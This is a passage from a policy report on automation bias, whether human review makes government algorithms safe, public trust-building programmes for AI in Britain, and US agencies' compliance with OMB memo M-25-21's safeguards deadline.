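A low or steady error rate can make people less watchful. In the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people caught about a third of an automated monitor's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low reliability. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), a study of 181 professional recruiters, those with a better AI spent less time on each CV and judged applicants less accurately than those with a worse one. People may trust a good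 system about as much as it deserves on average and still not be watching when it fails. The Dutch participants, by contrast, saw a prediction that visibly clashed with the other evidence, which made the error easier to notice.

A reviewer who can check the advice against other evidence has a chance of spotting a mistake, as the participants in the teacher experiments did. The doctors in Pakistan had the case notes, but had to work out the right diagnosis from them. The Dutch caseworkers could examine the documents a family sent in, but not the reason for the warning. An explanation of the algorithm does not replace independent evidence and may add nothing, as in the police experiment.

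The timing of advice also affects how people use it. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people who received an algorithm's advice on every case responded to it weakly and often failed to recognise the cases where it would have helped them most. Those who received it only when the algorithm's estimate was likely to be better than their own first guess responded more strongly and made more accurate predictions. Participants also gradually imitated the algorithm after repeated exposure, so people may absorb its biases even when they think they are deciding for themselves.

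### Does a human reviewer make a flawed system safe?

Many governments rely on a human reviewer to make automated decisions acceptable. European data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and American federal policy requires human oversight of high-impact AI. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, criticises this reliance on human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He found three approaches in the 41 policies he examined. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require the human contribution to be meaningful.

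Green first objects that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and they override it in ways that can make decisions less accurate or less fair. He then argues that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look legitimate. A government can justify adopting a tool it could not otherwise defend by pointing to the official who signs off on its output. If something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the people who bought or designed the system.

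The Dutch model fits this argument well. A human reviewed every case it selected, so formally the model made no decisions about the selected families. But the reviewers could not tell that nationality had contributed to a score, let alone remove its effect. They could correct individual files, but not the discrimination in how files were selected.

There is also good evidence that officials can correct an algorithm's errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made the system show wrong scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault and sometimes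 needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the system. In a later study of the same county, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, which the workers' decisions reduced to 9.

Unlike the Dutch caseworkers, these workers had independent information about what the score was meant to predict, because they heard the caller's allegations and could search the family's records. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight works only if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, enough self-control to use both, and intentions that fit the role. Centrelink's compliance officers knew the debts were wrong but had no power to stop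 them. The Dutch caseworkers had some power but too little knowledge, and worked for managers who wanted savings.

Accountability can improve the last of these conditions. In a follow-up to their simulator study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. An office that judges its staff by how much money they recover is not holding them accountable for the accuracy of their decisions.

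Green does not rule out human review, but he wants agencies to show, before they deploy an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that experiments support the planned form of oversight. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the justification. Defenders of human review could accept most of this, since their best example comes from a county that let outside researchers study its system. It is less clear who would check the agency's evidence. A department under orders to adopt AI would be writing the justification for its own project, and the tax authority's false answers in 2017 suggest that whoever checks it needs the power to demand the department's files.

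## Programmes meant to build public trust in AI

Caseworkers and doctors can see the advice an AI system gives them, but most citizens never see what a public body's system produces, so their trust depends on what other people tell them about it. Governments and the organisations that advise them now try to raise that trust with public events, labels, certificates and training. These programmes can increase people's trust in AI without making them better at telling reliable systems from unreliable ones, and organisers usually measure only how much trust has risen.

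### The argument from low adoption

The Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, makes one of the fullest cases for raising trust. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) reports the results of an Ipsos survey of 3,727 UK adults, conducted for the institute. Some 38% named a lack of trust in AI's content as a barrier to using it, more than named privacy (32%) or ethics (28%). About twice as many people saw AI as a risk to the economy as saw it as an opportunity.

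Gilbert and Zandermann argue that distrust on this scale will keep useful tools from being adopted and make it hard for the government to get the growth it expects from AI. They compare AI with genetically modified crops, which could reduce hunger but have a small market in many countries because the public is suspicious of them. They want "justified trust" rather than uncritical acceptance, and say that marketing cannot produce such trust. They recommend that public bodies test each system in real use and publish the results. They would judge a system by whether it improves on the service it replaces.

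All of this is compatible with calibrated trust, but their paper's subtitle is *Building Public Trust to Accelerate Adoption*. A government that judges a trust programme by adoption will count every refusal to use AI as a failure, including justified refusals.

They also wrongly say that SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, falsely accused about 26,000 people. That number comes from the childcare benefits scandal. A court stopped the government from using SyRI in 2020 because the law behind it did too little to protect privacy, whereas in the childcare scandal the courts upheld the harsh rules for years.

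### Does using AI create justified trust?

Among people in work, 56% of those who had not used generative AI in the past year saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work every week. People who already trust AI are more likely to start using it, and that alone could produce the whole gap, so a government can't conclude from these figures that getting people to try AI would build trust.

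The survey found that roughly 23% of workers use AI weekly and 45% do not use it at all. At the survey's rates, a group of 1,000 workers would include 230 weekly users, 60 of whom see AI as a risk, and 450 non-users, 252 of whom do. If nobody had ever changed their mind, 60 of the 312 worried people in these two groups (19%) would have taken up AI, compared with 170 of the 368 others (46%). Unworried people would only have to be about 2.4 times as likely as worried people to take up AI to produce the survey's results, which is easy to believe.

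Gilbert and Zandermann acknowledge that the relationship between using AI and viewing it favourably is "potentially circular". When they controlled for age, gender, education, income, occupation and ethnicity, weekly users were still about 20% more likely to see AI as an opportunity for society. These controls don't rule out circularity, because two people of the same age, job and income can have different opinions of AI before either has tried it. They also suggest that adoption might create its own momentum "regardless of causality", but it can do so only if using AI changes people's minds. A researcher could test this by giving randomly chosen people access to a tool and comparing their views with everyone else's some months later.

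Even a causal effect would not show that the added trust was justified. Someone who uses a chatbot every week may have learned what it does badly, or may have stopped noticing its mistakes, as the simulator pilots did with their automated aid. Using a chatbot also gives a person little evidence about whether a welfare agency's algorithm works well.

The largest international survey casts doubt on the idea that people mainly need to trust AI more. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Yet 66% of employees who used AI had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of it. In the countries that an earlier survey had also covered,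 people had become less trusting as they used AI more, the opposite of what the momentum theory predicts.

These are self-reports, and an employee who once forwarded an unchecked summary may count the same as one who never checks anything. Some tasks, such as wording a party invitation, also don't need checking. But the 56% suggests that many people should have looked more carefully. They were wary of AI but relied on it carelessly, so a campaign that made them less wary would not reduce the mistakes and might add to them.

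### The Magic Notes deliberation

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, asks small groups of people to learn about a particular AI tool, discuss it and rate it. It then summarises their views on a label for public bodies considering the tool. One of the first tools assessed was Beam's Magic Notes, which records and transcribes a social worker's meeting with a client and drafts a summary. The social worker is supposed to correct the draft before it goes on file. More than 100 councils were already piloting the tool.

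Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* describes 18 sessions held in September and October 2025 with 137 people. A recruitment agency chose 101 of them to broadly reflect the UK population, and the other 36 were receiving social care. Each person spent about three and a half hours in a session, online or in person, and was paid £70 or £90. At the start, 46% of participants agreed that they trusted public sector organisations to use AI responsibly, compared with 40% in a national poll of 2,050 adults that Nesta commissioned.

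Participants learned about Magic Notes from short videos. An independent expert had assessed the tool, but the videos' information came mostly from surveys and interviews in more than 50 council pilots and from tests by Beam's engineers. Nesta's staff, an AI expert and Beam then reviewed the scripts for accuracy and balance. In half of the sessions, participants could also question an expert. Participants gave a lot of weight to the pilots' finding that 93% of social workers valued the tool and wanted to keep it. But this figure measures how much staff like Magic Notes, and overworked staff may well like a tool that saves them hours even if its summaries are inaccurate.

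By the end of the discussion, 83% of the general public group felt positive about social workers using Magic Notes, and 74% thought its benefits outweighed its risks. The share of all participants who trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly rose from 46% to 58%, or about 16 more people. Nesta describes no control group, so it is impossible to tell how much of this rise came from what people learned. Some of it may have come from taking part in a paid discussion that participants rated 9 out of 10 for enjoyment, or from guessing what the organisers hoped to hear. A control group could have answered the same questions before and after three hours of conversation about something else.

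Participants were much less worried about Magic Notes than about AI tools in general, and Beam took this as a sign that its safeguards were working. But Nesta asked about AI in general near the start and about Magic Notes only after the videos had explained how Beam dealt with each risk. No one recorded what participants thought of Magic Notes beforehand, so the difference does not show that they changed their minds about it.

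The people who ran the project were open about wanting trust to rise. Kathy Peach, who directs the Nesta centre responsible, said the process helps people to "overcome initial concerns", wording that implies the concerns are mistaken. According to Nesta, its advisory group included staff from the organisations behind both tools tested. The funding, however, came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit known for its warnings about advanced AI.

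Nesta's consultation reassured people, but it also collected their complaints. Participants feared that social workers too busy to write notes would also be too busy to check the tool's notes, so they asked for spot checks by managers. They also wanted clear rules for when clients refuse to be recorded. Several groups objected that the consultation should have taken place before the councils adopted the tool, and Nesta published the objection. Beam welcomed all of the recommendations. Collecting complaints like these can make a tool more trustworthy, whether or not it increases public trust.

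### Would the same process reject a poor tool?

Nesta has shown that people can approve of a tool after going through its process. To learn whether their approval depends on the tool's quality, someone would have to put a bad tool through the same process. For example, Nesta could invent two versions of a note-taking tool, one that makes a serious error in 2% of summaries and one that does so in 20%, and randomly assign groups to them. If 80% of people approved of the better version and 75% approved of the worse one, the process would mainly be producing approval regardless of quality. If the figures were 80% and 30%, participants would be using what they had learned. This would test what Lee and See call resolution, which is how closely trust follows capability.

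A tougher test would present the bad version of the tool as its developer might, describing satisfied staff and leaving out the error rate. Participants can hardly reject a tool for a fault they haven't been told about, and Nesta's videos relied heavily on information from the developer. If most groups still approved, the weakness would lie in the evidence they were given, not in their judgement.

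The first pilot comes closest to such a test. It covered Consult, a government tool that sorts the public's responses to official consultations into themes. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), developed the tool. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports the views of 144 people in May and June 2025.

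| | Magic Notes | Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, before | 46% | 34% |
| Trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, after | 58% | 45% |
| Felt positive about the use of the tool | 83% | 60% |
| Thought its benefits outweighed its risks | 74% | 45% |
| Were comfortable with its level of risk | 72% | 42% |

Participants did not approve of everything Nesta showed them. After hearing the incubator's plans, more than three-quarters still worried that somebody could manipulate Consult by feeding it misleading responses. One participant called the plans for its environmental impact "wishful thinking". Participants could therefore distinguish to some extent between the tools, or at least between the explanations they heard. It is impossible to say whether they did so correctly, because nobody compared the two tools' reliability and the Consult group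 was less trusting to begin with.

Trust in the public sector's use of AI rose by 12 points in one pilot and 11 in the other. People who had just been lukewarm about a government tool still came away trusting government more on AI. They may have been responding to being consulted, which is reasonable to value but is not evidence about the systems they were not asked about.

Little independent evidence existed for the participants to use. Coram, a children's charity, reports that Magic Notes transcripts were more than 96% accurate in a pilot, against a target of 85% (Coram, 2025). If that is the share of words it got right, the transcript of an hour's conversation of 9,000 words might contain up to 360 errors. Most would be harmless, but a missing "not" could change the meaning of a child protection file. The figure covers only transcripts, whereas social workers often rely on the summaries.

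In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Imogen Parker (2026) of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, summarises research on AI transcription in 17 local authorities. Social workers were enthusiastic about the tools and said they freed up time. But they had caught serious errors, including false reports that a client was suicidal, though Parker does not say which products made which mistakes. Some spent a few minutes checking each document and others spent hours. Councils had no detailed information on how the tools compared in accuracy or bias. Parker adds that the tools may still do as well as a stretched social worker's own notes, but nobody has systematically made this comparison, which Gilbert and Zandermann ask for.

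### A controlled experiment on the same kind of tool

In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), from the University of York and elsewhere, report an experiment with the comparison groups that Nesta lacked. They recruited 1,127 carers in England through an online panel and analysed the answers of 1,102. Everyone read about Alex, a man or woman with mobility problems who becomes tearful while a social worker assesses what help to offer. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three endings, in which the social worker typed notes by hand, used an AI summary after checking and correcting it, or used an AI summary without checking it.

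Participants then rated the fairness of the process on nine measures, each on a five-point scale. On whether the social worker had enough information for a fair decision, the average was 3.66 for handwritten notes, 3.69 for the checked AI summary and 2.86 for the unchecked one. The gap between the two AI versions is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is large for a change of one paragraph. The checked AI summary did not differ significantly from handwritten notes on six of the nine measures. It scored lower on privacy (3.38 against 3.96), on treating Alex as a person, and on collecting no more information than necessary.

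This is encouraging evidence on calibration in one respect, because carers rated AI much lower when the safeguard was missing. However, the story told them that the social worker had reviewed the summary to make sure it was accurate. A real council can promise a review without knowing how long staff will spend on it. If people fully trust the promise, a weak check will earn as much trust as a thorough one, which is close to Green's complaint that human oversight makes flawed systems look legitimate.

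### When disclosure lowers trust in a sound system

Several experiments test how people react when they learn that AI was involved, and most find that trust falls. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) ran a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people in the UK. People who saw an AI label on an article about a proposed policy thought the article less accurate and were less interested in the policy than people who saw no label. But they supported the policy just as much and were no more concerned about online misinformation in general.

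Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested whether such a label helps people tell good content from bad. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, they added the label "AI-generated" to true and false news headlines, some written by people and some by AI. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. Its effect was about a third as large as that of a label calling the headline false. The general campaign in the worked example at the start of this report has the opposite effect on trust, but fails for the same reason, because it does not help people tell good from bad.

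Altay and Gilardi also found that "AI-generated" labels reduced trust in headlines because people assumed a machine had produced them without human supervision. A label that explained what the human did might therefore reduce trust less, and the York experiment suggests that it would, at least if people believed the label.

Disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust more when the label applies to a person. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments on what they call the transparency dilemma. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%. An agency with an accurate tool thus has a motive not to disclose it, and some groups in Nesta's Consult sessions worried that disclosure would put people off responding to consultations. But Schilke and Reimann found that trust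 fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI, so concealment is risky even for an agency that cares only about its reputation.

Telling people that an algorithm was involved in a decision is worth some lost trust, because people who do not know this cannot ask whether the algorithm went wrong. For a public body, this is a stronger reason to disclose than its own reputation. But disclosure does not show how often the algorithm is wrong, so an agency should not expect it to replace an error rate.

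### Seals, warnings and training

A certificate is supposed to tell people something about quality that a bare label does not. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, a study for DSIT, examined certification as part of the department's effort to build public trust in new technology. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people and found that a certification label raised their trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. That is useful if only good systems can get the label, but the survey measured the label's effect, and a label on a weak system would presumably have raised trust too.

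*In Seal We Trust?* (2024), by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, reports that certification seals generally made no difference to trust in an AI system, but raised it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. If a government that promotes AI also issues the seal, people who trust the government may accept a poor system, while those who suspect the seal is promotional may disregard it even when the system is good.

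Information about a particular answer seems to work better than information about AI as a whole. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from an AI search tool that expressed doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". These participants agreed with the tool less often and got more questions right than people who saw the same answers without the doubt. They seem to have done better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. An evaluation that measured only trust would have recorded a failure, because trust fell even though decisions improved.

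Vague warnings give people limited help in judging AI advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic puzzles and on estimating numbers from images. A disclaimer and two other interventions reduced overreliance, but they generally did not help people to take good advice and refuse bad advice. Even accurate information can make people too distrustful. Jingshu Li and colleagues (2024) studied AI systems whose stated confidence did not match how often they were right. People who were helped to see the mismatch misused overconfident systems less, but they also distrusted the systems more and passed up useful help.

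The evidence on training is also mixed. Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin (2022) randomly assigned people to different tutorials before they made decisions with a machine learning model. An interactive tutorial about that specific model reduced overreliance among people who were good at the task, but made no difference for people who were bad at it and had less basis for spotting errors. In the trial in Pakistan, doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted mistakes, which suggests that general instruction is not enough to prevent overreliance, even among experts.

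Teaching people about AI may make them less willing to use it, although promoters of AI literacy often expect it to increase adoption. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were typically more receptive to using it, because it seemed magical to them. This is a correlation, so teaching people about AI might not change their interest in using it. If it did reduce their interest, a literacy programme could improve people's understanding of AI but miss the adoption target it was funded to meet.

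### What the public asks for

British surveys suggest that many people would prefer stricter rules to more persuasion. In a DSIT (2026) survey of 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026, 74% were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate, and 80% agreed that legislation was needed to make AI safer. The concern about accuracy is justified, since AI systems still give inaccurate information, though it may be a problem for a department that wants more people to use AI. A campaign that reduced this concern without improving the systems would leave public trust less well matched to how reliable the systems are.

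Ministers may also be the wrong people to persuade the public to trust AI. Only 38% of respondents trusted ministers and members of parliament at least a fair amount to give accurate information about science and technology, compared with 75% for university scientists.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, have asked what would make people more comfortable with AI. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute took particular care to include people with low incomes or few digital skills and people of Black or Asian ethnicity, whom surveys often miss. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72% of the 3,513 respondents said this, up from 62% two years earlier. NatCen, a social research organisation, reports that concern about using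 AI to decide who is eligible for welfare rose from 44% to 59% over the same period, the sharpest rise for any use the survey covered. Some 58% thought that an independent regulator should help ensure that AI is safe.

A later poll of 1,928 adults found even more support, perhaps because it asked how important independent regulation was. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, reports that 89% called it important, and that 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs before the public's when regulating AI. She argues that proving products safe before they go on sale would build confidence faster than promotion, and points to family doctors and police forces that have held back from using AI because the rules are unclear. Her poll cannot show that confidence would grow faster this way, because people who say that rules would reassure them may not behave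 differently once the rules exist. The poll also found that 89% agreed that companies should prove AI safe first, but this is easy to agree with when nobody has explained which useful products would be delayed or never released.

Helen Margetts, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, drew a related lesson from the Blair Institute's survey. She said in the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* that enthusiasm for AI is strongly related to trust in the public institutions that manage and regulate it. That gives a government with a growth target a good reason to fund a strong regulator. But the government also has a reason to settle for one that only looks strong, because a regulator, like a seal, can reassure people just by existing. To calibrate trust, the regulator would also have to name the systems that fail its checks,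 including those the government is promoting.

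## The United States: a federal order to speed up AI use and its safety deadline

On 3 April 2025 the United States government told federal agencies to use more AI and to stop using, within a year, any high-impact AI tool that still lacked basic safeguards. Both instructions are in memorandum M-25-21 from Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The deadline was a rare test of whether a government would withdraw tools it was also promoting.

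### What the memorandum requires

OMB's memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) carries out an executive order that President Trump signed in his first week back in office. Vought told agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach", clear away rules that slow AI down and buy American products where possible. The largest agencies had 180 days to publish strategies for doing so. The memo also covers independent regulators such as the NRC, but only the AI they use themselves, not the rules they write for industry.

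Officials expected wider use to improve public opinion. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said in the White House announcement that the policy would increase "public trust through the Federal use of AI". Wider use would lead to trust only if the tools worked well. The memo's section on public trust is more cautious and consists mainly of safeguards.

Every agency had to name a Chief AI Officer within 60 days. The officer promotes AI within the agency, keeps the public inventory of its AI uses, oversees compliance with the safeguards, certifies pilot projects and can waive a safeguard. The job in effect gives one person a dual mandate. OMB is in a similar position, since it ordered the acceleration, chairs the council of Chief AI Officers and receives the agencies' reports on safeguards. No body outside this chain has to approve a tool, although auditors can investigate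 it later. Carrigan would recognise an advantage in this arrangement, because an officer who only checked risks might hear about a project late and have little say in its design.

AI counts as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memo lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, benefit fraud detection, facial recognition in public places and federal hiring. The definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so none of the safeguards would have applied to Robodebt's income averaging.

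Agencies must apply seven safeguards to high-impact AI:

- test it before deployment;
- assess its impact, including its expected benefit compared with the existing process;
- monitor it for harm;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- let users and the public comment.

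Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the impact assessment, and a named official must then sign to accept the risk. OMB encourages agencies to choose an official who is accountable for what the tool is meant to achieve. That official understands the work and must answer for a failure, but also gets credit if the tool goes into use.

Agencies can avoid some or all of the safeguards in three ways. An official can decide that a use on the list does not meet the definition of high-impact. The Chief AI Officer can waive a safeguard if applying it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Pilot projects are exempt if they are small and short and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. People affected by a pilot should be able to opt out "when possible".

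By 3 April 2026, agencies had to document the safeguards for any other high-impact use or "safely discontinue" it. The memo sets no penalty for an agency that did neither.

### How it differs from the 2024 memo

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which OMB had issued under President Biden in March 2024 with the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The earlier memo was more cautious in tone, but it already required each Chief AI Officer to advocate AI's benefits "within their agency and to the public" while also managing its risks and deciding on waivers.

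| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |
| When agencies must presume that a listed use is risky | When AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | When AI is a principal basis for the decision |
| Who can decide that a listed use is not covered | Only the Chief AI Officer, after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate" official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing |
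| When OMB learns of that decision | Within 30 days | On request, according to the main text, though a closing summary suggests yearly |
| Ground for a waiver | More risk overall, or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations | The same |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required | Not required |
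| Letting people choose a human instead | Required where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Testing for different results across demographic groups | Required | Not required, though the assessment must cover unlawful discrimination |

The ground for a waiver is almost word for word the same in the 2024 and 2025 memos. This does not support the conclusion in *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026), by Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, that the 2025 version allows waivers more freely. The bigger change is in who can decide that a tool needs no safeguards at all. In 2024 only the Chief AI Officer could do this, based on a risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within a month. A more junior official can now do it with a written notice, although the Chief AI Officer can reverse the decision and the agency must publish a summary of it.

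M-24-10 also used the "principal basis" wording to define risky AI, but it applied a broader test to its list of uses presumed to be risky. A listed tool that significantly influenced a decision needed the safeguards until the Chief AI Officer ruled otherwise. Under M-25-21, the narrower "principal basis" test decides whether the presumption applies at all.

M-25-21 also deleted M-24-10's explicit requirement that agencies train operators to combat automation bias, which bears directly on overtrust. It instead requires training that prepares operators to interpret and act on a tool's output and manage its risks. A conscientious agency would still teach operators to doubt the tool, but one that taught them only to use it could probably argue that it had complied.

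### What the inventories showed before the deadline

Federal agencies' public inventories for 2025 listed about 3,600 uses of AI, almost 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventories did not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. Some of the growth came from better reporting. NASA, for example, went from 18 uses to 425, mostly because it began to include research tools.

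The share of AI uses that agencies marked as risky fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, although the number of such uses rose from 351 to 445, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Part of the drop came from NASA, which added more than 400 tools, almost none of them high-impact. Without NASA, the share would have been about 14%. Agencies also put 110 uses in a new category for tools they had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. If agencies had counted those 110 as high-impact, the government-wide share would have been about 15%.

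Brookings could match more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of those that agencies had marked as risky in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the tool was not a principal basis for a decision. Eight uses were newly labeled high-impact.

More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. This does not prove that the safeguards were missing, and agencies first published these inventories in January 2026, before the safeguards were due. But most agencies still had a lot to do in ten weeks.

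### What happened on 3 April 2026

FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline and published the results as *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs, which has most of the government's high-impact uses, had the most work to do. It completed all nine safeguard fields in its inventory for 90 deployed tools, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to development, where the rules did not yet apply.

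Some agencies did stop using tools. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short of the standards, and was left with one high-impact tool, which removes personal information from documents. NASA said it had removed uses that did not meet the requirements. The State Department retired one pilot. None of these agencies appears to have given up a major tool, so the deadline may have had little effect on their work.

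Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some of their AI uses. The Energy Department reclassified its only two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, so it no longer had to apply the required safeguards to them. This may have been right, because the definition depends on what people do with a tool, and an assistant that drafts emails is not a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But the same assistant could also rank job applicants, and the department did not answer FedScoop's questions. The Environmental Protection Agency removed the label from a records system and had not yet met all the requirements for its one remaining deployed high-impact tool.

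Several inventories were incomplete or puzzling. NASA said its one high-impact tool had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had finished the independent review. The State Department listed no appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The General Services Administration, which arranges cheap AI contracts for other agencies, did not sort its uses by risk at all. FedScoop described only one waiver, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool did not need a waiver because the Energy Department had not classed it as high-impact.

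The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security neither replied nor published an update in time for FedScoop's report. Homeland Security has some of the most sensitive uses of AI, including Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people from photographs. The department published its update months late, with some uses downgraded and some of its earlier entries about safeguards removed.

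Even a complete inventory entry is weak evidence that a tool is safe. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), seven of the nine fields are multiple-choice questions, such as whether the agency has tested the tool or has an appeal process. None of them requires the test results, so Veterans Affairs could complete all nine for a tool without publishing how often it is wrong. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the department's 2025 inventory had less detail about protecting veterans than its 2024 one. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* criticizes agencies for typically describing a tool in a sentence and, in practice, generally not consulting the public. The inventories therefore give outsiders little help in deciding which tools to trust.

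### When is AI "a principal basis"?

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the civil service, encouraged agencies to use the high-impact label less. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports the office's advice that AI is usually not high-impact when it writes job announcements, helps evaluate applicants or checks files before an offer. Hiring is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but the personnel office reasoned that if an official independently reviews the supporting data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's review is what justifies the decision.

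The office was trying to correct agencies' lack of trust in AI. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. That caution is harmful if it makes hiring slower or worse. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected to the advice on evaluating applicants. A tool that summarises candidates and makes recommendations will probably have a large effect on who gets the job, and under this advice nobody would have to test it first.

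Whether the advice is safe depends on how thoroughly the official reviews the tool's output. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and each file takes 15 minutes to read properly. An independent review of every file would take 100 hours, while reading only the 20 that the tool ranks highest would take five. The manager may choose independently among those 20, but the tool's ranking alone eliminated the other 380. By the personnel office's own reasoning, the tool was a principal basis for those rejections and should have had the safeguards. An agency that looked only at how the manager chose the winner could easily conclude otherwise.

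There may also be too few people to do the reviews. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. Rojas was speaking mainly of software agents that do IT work, and wanted to restrict their access and monitor them continuously. A Customs and Border Protection official at the same event disagreed. Still, one part of the government is excusing tools from safeguards because people will check their output, while an official in another part says there are not enough people to do this.

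### Did the acceleration order cause the gaps?

Federal agencies had a poor record of meeting AI requirements long before M-25-21. A 2019 executive order, issued during Trump's first term, led to a requirement that 40 agencies publish plans for regulating AI, but only five did. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* found that OMB was among the bodies at fault, because it had not yet issued the guidance on agencies' use of AI that a 2020 law required.

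The Small Business Administration was failing to disclose its AI uses before the order. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the agency published none of the required inventories from 2021 to 2024 and released its first in March 2026. That inventory listed seven uses, all at an early stage and none high-impact. In September 2026, the agency's inspector general still thought it needed a governance board and a better way to classify high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

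Agencies did better in 2024, when the White House was pressing them about risk. GAO's September report, *Artificial Intelligence*, found that they had fully met all 13 management and hiring requirements that GAO selected from Biden's executive order. But those were mostly tasks for a few central offices, and meeting them did not make any particular tool safer.

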